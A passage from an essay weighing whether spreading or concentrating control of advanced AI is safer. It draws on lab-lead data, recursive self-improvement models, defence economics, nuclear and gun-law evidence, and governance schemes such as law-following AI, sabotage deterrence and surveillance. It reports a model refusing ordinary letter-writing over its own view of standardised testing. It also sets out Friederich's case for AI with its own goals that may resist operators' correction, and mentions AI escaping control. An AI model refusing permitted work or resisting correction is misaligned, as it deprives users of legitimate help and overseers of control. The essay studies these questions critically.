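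The outcome also depends on whether the locusts can take what others already hold. If defence has the advantage in space, locusts would get more of the unclaimed territory by expanding faster, but could not drive everyone else out. One commenter thought such an advantage about 80% likely, and so estimated that leaving locusts alone would reduce the future's value by only about a fifth. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence about wars nobody has fought.

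Carlsmith's remedy is to limit competition, by forbidding people to create agents with such values or by restricting expansion and military build-up. He thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this, despite the danger that the enforcers become tyrants or that society stops learning. This is a serious problem for the argument for spreading control of AI, because somebody would have to be strong enough to enforce the limits on everyone.

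### How long leads last at present

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, held the highest score for about a year. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

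This count includes cases in which a laboratory replaced its own best model, so it overstates how often the lead passed from one laboratory to another. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI ranked first for most of the time between August 2025 and June 2026, with an interruption of about three weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. But its lead was small. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

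The gap between countries is wider. Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. It also found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Kokotajlo feared that a six-month lead would be too large to overcome but was more hopeful about rivals within three months. By that standard, the leading American companies are close enough to check each other, but Chinese companies may be too far behind to check them.

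These figures describe models that outsiders could test. A laboratory may use a better model internally for months, as Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview suggests. A lag of the same number of months also matters more if progress speeds up. If AI improved three times as fast, a rival seven months behind would trail by as much progress as AI now makes in 21 months.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

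The lag would matter most if AI made AI research faster, and the faster research then produced AI that sped it up further. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong this feedback would have to be. They ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that

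return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of research on capability > 1.

The first term measures how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The last term measures how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve, and they estimate it at 6.5 from Epoch's data. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

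To see how close the laboratories are to the threshold of 15% a point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Staff at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9% a point, and reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from people's estimates of their own productivity. A doubling would be only 4% a point.

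An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, though. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those points would have returned 19%, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. They also cite a test of research decisions in which Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

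Shortages could still stop the feedback. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, so AI that produces ten times as many ideas may have to wait for the same machines. The easiest improvements may also run out. AI could get much better at tasks with quick, checkable results, such as mathematics and programming, while advancing slowly in work whose results are slower or harder to check. An advantage in programming alone would help someone hack computer systems but not build an industrial base.

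*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI self-improvement with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in the next generation of AI. In the model, AI research can cross that threshold before anybody notices faster progress, so a lack of visible acceleration isn't proof of safety. Progress can also be fast for other reasons without crossing the threshold.

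If the line is crossed, those with the best models and the most hardware will benefit first. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in skill between companies or states could then become large differences in power, and that political elites might use a temporary surge in power to capture institutions. A group hiding with a downloaded model and a few rented machines would run short of computing power long before it caught up. For the next few years, the heads of large laboratories and the governments that can command them are therefore more likely to gain total control.

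## Who does the checking, and under what rules

Stopping a laboratory or a government from taking total control, or containing a lone attacker, requires people who will watch them, object in time and pay for defences. The sixth premise of the distribution argument is that the decent majority will do this work, but much of the benefit goes to people who do none of it. For example, someone who pays to find and fix a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who runs it.

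### Free riding

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian calculated how much effort people put into protecting something they share. He used Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot cases, and a third in which safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts.

When safety depends on everyone's combined effort, each person stops once doing more is no longer worth it to them. Suppose each user values safety at 10 and avoiding a unit of effort at 1, and each unit cuts the remaining chance of failure by about 63%. A lone user would stop when the chance of failure had fallen to 10%, and so would a hundred users sharing the system, because beyond that point nobody gains by doing more alone. As a group, they would do best to bring the chance down to 0.1%, which takes only three times the total effort.

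If people differ in their gains and costs, the one with the most to gain relative to their costs does all the work and the others do nothing. The same happens in best-shot cases. Free riding therefore does least harm when somebody has a lot at stake. A cloud company that depends on a piece of free software may fix it for everyone, while a million users who each care a little leave it alone. Adding principals helps only if one of them cares more than anyone already there, or can do the work at lower cost.

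In weakest-link cases, one person's strong protection can't make up for another's weak protection, so the problem is people who find protection expensive. Suppose each unit of effort costs nine users 1 each and a tenth user 5. The tenth stops adding effort once the chance of failure falls to 50%, and the others then have no reason to do more. The best level for the group is a 14% chance of failure, and the nine would gain enough from reaching it to pay the tenth for the extra effort.

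Varian considers liability as a remedy. Where efforts add up, a court can charge everyone's losses to whoever could have prevented the failure most cheaply. In weakest-link cases, the court has to set a standard of care and hold people liable if they fall below it. Both rules work only if a court can identify the careless party and make them pay, which would be hard after a pandemic that began with one person in another country.

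Varian also considers an attacker, who gives up if, relative to what each side has at stake, the defender's cost of effort is lower than the attacker's. Otherwise, the attacks continue and the defender has to do everything possible. Suppose effort costs both sides 1 per unit, the attacker stands to gain 5, and 100 defenders each have 1 at stake. An alliance with all 100 at stake would make the attacker give up, but a single defender considering only their own loss would not. The majority's greater resources therefore deter an attacker only if someone can spend them on everyone's behalf.

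Economists usually conclude that a national government must supply defence because people would otherwise free ride. Coyne and Goodman question this in *Polycentric Defense* (2020) by looking at units smaller than a nation. Their approach suits much of cybersecurity, because a company that secures its own network gets most of the benefit and has good reason to pay. It suits pandemics less well, since a town that filters its air also protects places that will never contribute.

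### Unequal access to defence

People often neglect even defences that mainly benefit themselves. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* begins from the observation that most people say they care about computer security but don't install any, even though it is readily available.

This neglect does more harm as attackers improve. Suppose AI makes attackers ten times as productive, and makes organisations that use it for defence ten times as hard to break into. A bank that uses it is about as safe as before, but a clinic that doesn't may suffer ten times as many break-ins, or more if attackers give up on the bank and turn to the clinic. Average security could improve while small companies, schools and volunteer software maintainers become much less safe.

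Zuckerberg's plan for free personal agents is a reasonable answer to part of this problem. An agent that installs updates and checks suspicious messages without being asked would make protection easier for the people who now find it hardest, and in weakest-link cases those people determine how safe everyone is.

Free AI agents would do less for old industrial systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that flaws in power and water systems can go unrepaired for years or even decades. Operators may be unable to interrupt service, or may depend on software that is outdated or whose maker has gone out of business. An agent can write a repair for an abandoned control program, but someone still has to test it and accept the risk of a blackout.

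### What the examples assume

Zuckerberg's argument about misuse depends on a state stronger than any citizen, much as his lawyer example depends on a court. The essay Meta published says society must ensure that the defenders who restrain bad actors always have more power and resources, but it also calls for a balance of power that favours individuals. Both are possible if the state can defeat any one citizen but not all of them together. A state whose army consists of obedient machines might be able to defeat them all.

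The essay also asks laboratories to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, but it promises a private mode that even Meta cannot see into. Meta could not report plans made in that mode, though police could still investigate purchases, movements and tips from acquaintances.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

Political scientists have debated for decades whether the spread of a dangerous technology can make people safer. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons would probably make war less likely. He reasoned that even a small chance of losing its cities is enough to keep a government from attacking a nuclear power. He thought this would also restrain new nuclear states, because their rulers want to survive too.

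Scott Sagan, who debated Kenneth Waltz in their book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), replied that military organisations control the weapons, and that they follow rigid routines, pursue their own interests and make mistakes. They may favour attacking a rival before it is fully armed, or fail to build forces that could survive a first strike. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American base in California went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile although nearby missiles were carrying nuclear warheads. Soviet observers could have mistaken the test for an attack.

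India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. Sagan took this as evidence that nuclear states do fight each other, while Waltz stressed that the war stayed small. Both readings fit the facts but don't show how risky the war was.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The nine nuclear states have held them for a combined total of roughly 500 years. That record is encouraging, but it is compatible with an annual risk of up to about 0.6% per state. If 100 states each had that risk independently, the chance of nuclear use in a given year would be 45%.

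The record also reflects strict limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. The materials are scarce, and most governments have promised not to build the weapons. Waltz's argument applies best to a few states with comparable AI, since each has territory to lose and can usually be identified after an attack. It does not apply to an anonymous destroyer who wants to die. Sagan's argument does not assume bad intentions, so it applies to reckless principals and even to decent ones, though AI that reliably follows orders might prevent some of the mistakes he describes.

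### Carrying guns

American laws on carrying concealed handguns come closer to the idea of arming a decent majority. Many states once let officials refuse a permit to anyone without a special need. Most later adopted right-to-carry laws, which require officials to issue a permit to almost anyone who may legally own a gun, and about half now require no permit. In 1997, the economists John Lott and David Mustard claimed that right-to-carry laws reduced violent crime because criminals feared meeting an armed victim.

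Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2019) found the opposite. For each of 33 states that adopted such a law between 1981 and 2007, they combined other states into a comparison group with a similar history of crime before the law. Ten years after adoption, violent crime was 13–15% higher than expected from the comparison groups. An earlier version, *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (2017), reports that murder and property crime also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. It also cites a five-year study in which victims of violent crime did not use or threaten to use a gun in 99.2% of cases.

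Donohue, Cai and colleagues (2022) then looked for the causes in *Why Does Right-to-Carry Cause Violent Crime to Increase?*, a study of 65 cities with more than 250,000 people. They estimated that right-to-carry laws led to 20% more violent crime, 50% more gun theft and a 9% drop in the share of violent crimes that police solved. The thefts moved guns from law-abiding people to criminals, and together with the drop in solved crimes they may explain at least 30% of the rise in violent crime.

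In principle, hidden protection can also benefit people who don't have it. Donohue and his co-authors cite a study of Lojack, a hidden device for tracing stolen cars, which found that car theft fell where the device became available. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one. Concealed guns might deter attackers in the same way, but robbery, the crime they should deter most, rose considerably.

In *Do Right to Carry Laws Increase Violent Crime?*, Moody and Marvell (2019) called the 13–15% result fragile and most likely wrong. They disputed how Donohue and his co-authors used population weights and built comparison groups. Donohue and his co-authors replied that coding errors affected every estimate in the critique, and that the critics' own comparison groups implied a 16% rise. NRA-ILA (2024), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, reported on a newer paper by Carl Moody and Lott.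 Using the number of permit holders, they found no significant increase in gun theft and no effect on police effectiveness.

Independent reviewers have moved towards Donohue's view. In 2005, a National Research Council panel judged the evidence too fragile to support any conclusion, though one of its 16 members partly endorsed Lott. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) gave its highest rating to the evidence that right-to-carry laws increase firearm violence, which RAND had previously rated as limited. RAND's final scheduled review of gun policy (2026) drew on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first, but its researchers said many areas still lacked rigorous work. The Rockefeller Institute's *Guns in Public* adds that most studies group laws that require a permit with newer ones that don't, so they may not measure the effect of the newer laws well.

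The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well supported, but its size is less certain. The studies are evidence against assuming that a decent majority deters a bad minority whenever both are better armed. But AI may also help people protect themselves in ways a handgun can't, such as by repairing a lock or developing a vaccine. The harm from AI also differs in kind from the ordinary crime measured in these studies, which a society can survive and reverse by changing the law.

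### Between full spread and monopoly

A society has options besides giving everyone equally capable, obedient AI or giving it to one ruler. The main ones differ in which bad principals they protect against and in who gets power.

| Arrangement | Whom it stops best | Who gains power | How far it overrides users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted AI that refuses some orders | Destroyers, extorters and reckless users who have no comparable model of their own | The company, and any government that can command it | Only on requests the company considers dangerous |
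| Law-following AI | People who need AI to commit crimes, including coup plotters | Those who make and interpret the law | On illegal orders |
| Deterrence between a few states | Would-be world rulers | The governments of those states | Very little |
| Shared surveillance | Destroyers and extorters whose preparations are visible | Those who run the system | Little directly, but users lose privacy |
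| Central control of dual-use capabilities | Destroyers | The central authority | Completely in restricted fields |
| AI that obeys no particular person | All kinds, if it works | The AI, and those who shape its goals | Almost completely |

### Refusals and law-following AI

A company that runs AI on its own machines can refuse a request, look for suspicious patterns across many requests and close an account. These measures mostly affect people who can't get the same help elsewhere. Open models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks by only a few months, so refusing a cyber request may delay an attacker rather than stop one. A patient attacker can also split a plan into harmless-looking questions and send them to several companies.

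Refusals can extend well beyond dangerous requests. Zuckerberg complains that one leading model refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. A company can use the same technical control to stop someone from making a pathogen or to impose its views on education, though the first doesn't require the second. Zuckerberg says Meta's board will have to approve the safety criteria for new models, which restrains the chief executive but leaves the decision inside the company.

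Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, has proposed law-following AI, which would obey its user only within the law. He and his co-authors use the term "AI henchmen" for loyal systems willing to break the law for their users. A human employee may refuse a criminal order for fear of prison, but an AI has no such fear, so its developers would have to build in the refusal.

Law-following AI leaves users free to pursue strange or selfish aims as long as they are legal, and it lets a public process rather than a company set the limits. It would also make a coup harder. Its main weakness is that a ruler may be able to change the law. In a dictatorship, law-following AI might report dissidents or help arrest them, and even in a democracy, an emergency decree could make an abusive order lawful. Developers would also have to decide what a system should do when courts disagree or two countries'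 laws conflict.

Neither arrangement restrains people who can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves. Either could reliably contain people intent on destruction only if the state controlled access to the strongest models or to the hardware those models need.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a balance among a few states. They expect rivals to sabotage any government that tries to use AI to dominate the world, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rivals would begin with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and, if necessary, strikes on data centres. They could also threaten other assets. Every government would expect this response, so none should try to dominate the others.

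The plan restrains would-be world rulers and reckless governments whose AI might escape their control. It depends on rivals finding their AI projects in time. If rivals need four months to notice a project and two more to disrupt it, they can stop one that takes a year but not one that takes five months.

Secrecy creates another difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI training is unpredictable enough for sabotage to pass as an ordinary failure. This reduces the risk of open conflict, but a government that blames its own software won't take the sabotage as a warning. It might also blame a rival for an accidental failure. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreeing beforehand on the steps of escalation, keeping data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that rivals don't attack facilities that only run consumer services.

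Deterrence between governments does not stop a president from using AI against citizens at home. It would not stop terrorists either, so Hendrycks and colleagues add strict controls to keep dangerous models and advanced chips away from them. They would spread a dual-use technology widely if it favours defence, and restrict it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. They leave open what to do if it favours attack but causes only local harm. They think biology and critical infrastructure both favour the attacker, so their proposal balances power among states but leaves states considerably more powerful than individuals.

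### Surveillance

Bostrom's preventive policing would look for destroyers directly, but they are so rare that even with an accurate system, most of the people flagged would be innocent. Suppose one person in a million is a destroyer, and a system detects 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. Among eight billion people, it would flag about 7,900 destroyers and about eight million innocent people.

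Monitoring hardware is less intrusive. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest licences that record where each advanced chip goes, cameras that reveal tampering, and chips that can detect which country they are in. AI inspectors could examine a data centre and report only whether it follows the rules, so rivals wouldn't learn its secrets. These measures are suited to finding a large secret project, but they would miss someone running a small open model at home. A large rented computer may also look much the same from outside whether it is being used to design medicines or poisons.

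Sharing control makes the system harder to abuse but easier to obstruct. Suppose five institutions oversee it, each with an independent 5% chance of being bad. If all five must approve a search, the chance that all are bad is about three in ten million, but the chance that at least one is bad and could block searches is 23%. If three approvals are enough, the chance of a bad majority is 0.12%. A majority rule is therefore a reasonable compromise, unless one party or president controls appointments to all five institutions.

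### Central control of dual-use capabilities

Supporters of central control worry about weapons that are cheap to make with AI and very hard to defend against. Threats of retaliation might restrain a few owners, but not thousands. Supporters therefore want a central authority, perhaps the American and Chinese governments together, to obtain the strongest AI first and remove or block its dangerous capabilities before the public gets it. For example, people could still use a superhuman AI medical researcher, but it would refuse to design a pathogen.

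Giving one authority control of AI strongly protects against people who want to cause destruction, if the authority can keep that control. It also gives a would-be ruler a single institution to capture, and the authority would need lasting superiority over everyone else to enforce its rules. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an American attempt at monopoly to provoke sabotage, because satellites could see the data centre and China would not wait to find out what the AI there could do. An agreement between the two governments might avoid that conflict, but would leave other countries dependent on both.

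One answer to the fear of tyranny is that rulers could provide for everyone cheaply. If output grew a thousandfold, giving everyone ten times today's average income would cost only 1% of it. Even a slightly generous ruler might pay that, and one altruistic member of the ruling group could threaten the others with the same weapons if they tried to stop the payments. This makes mass poverty less likely, but it gives the public no way to remove rulers who persecute them or refuse to pay.

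### AI that obeys no particular person

The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that liberal democracies, if they allow AI with general human-level ability or better at all, should not make it intent-aligned, meaning built to do what its operators intend. In his view, an AI that escapes its makers' control is mainly a danger during the transition, until people learn how to prevent it, while obedient AI is a permanent danger because every new operator may abuse it and a good operator may become corrupt. If the chance of catastrophic abuse were 1% a year, the chance over a century would be about 63%.

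Friederich considers spreading control among several operators but doubts that the balance of power among them would be stable, because hostile uses of AI could be covert and deniable, unlike a nuclear explosion, which crosses a clear line. He also considers confining the most powerful uses to elected leaders under strict rules. But an AI aligned with such a leader would resemble an army that puts the leader's wishes above those rules, so other people would have to stop an abuse without help from the strongest systems.

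He tentatively proposes instead to build AI with goals of its own, including respecting human rights and resisting takeover by any individual. He calls this symbiosis and compares the AI to a university system with academic freedom or a constitutional court. Companies could still own and profit from the AI, much as private utilities profit from supplying electricity under public regulation.

An AI that reliably refused harmful orders would stop people who want to destroy or extort as well as those who want to seize power, since none of them could order it to help. But the argument for spreading control assumes that AI does what its users want, and this approach gives up that assumption. People would also have to get the AI's goals right before losing much of their power to change them, because an AI that resists a tyrant may also resist a legitimate government that wants to correct a mistake.

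Countries that reject the arrangement could still build obedient AI and use it to attack. Friederich hopes democracies would develop their systems faster and grow rich enough to attract other countries, which would have to accept democratic rules and human rights before joining. He acknowledges that hurrying increases the risk of building an AI with dangerous goals, so the plan is much less attractive if that risk is greater than the risk of abuse by people.
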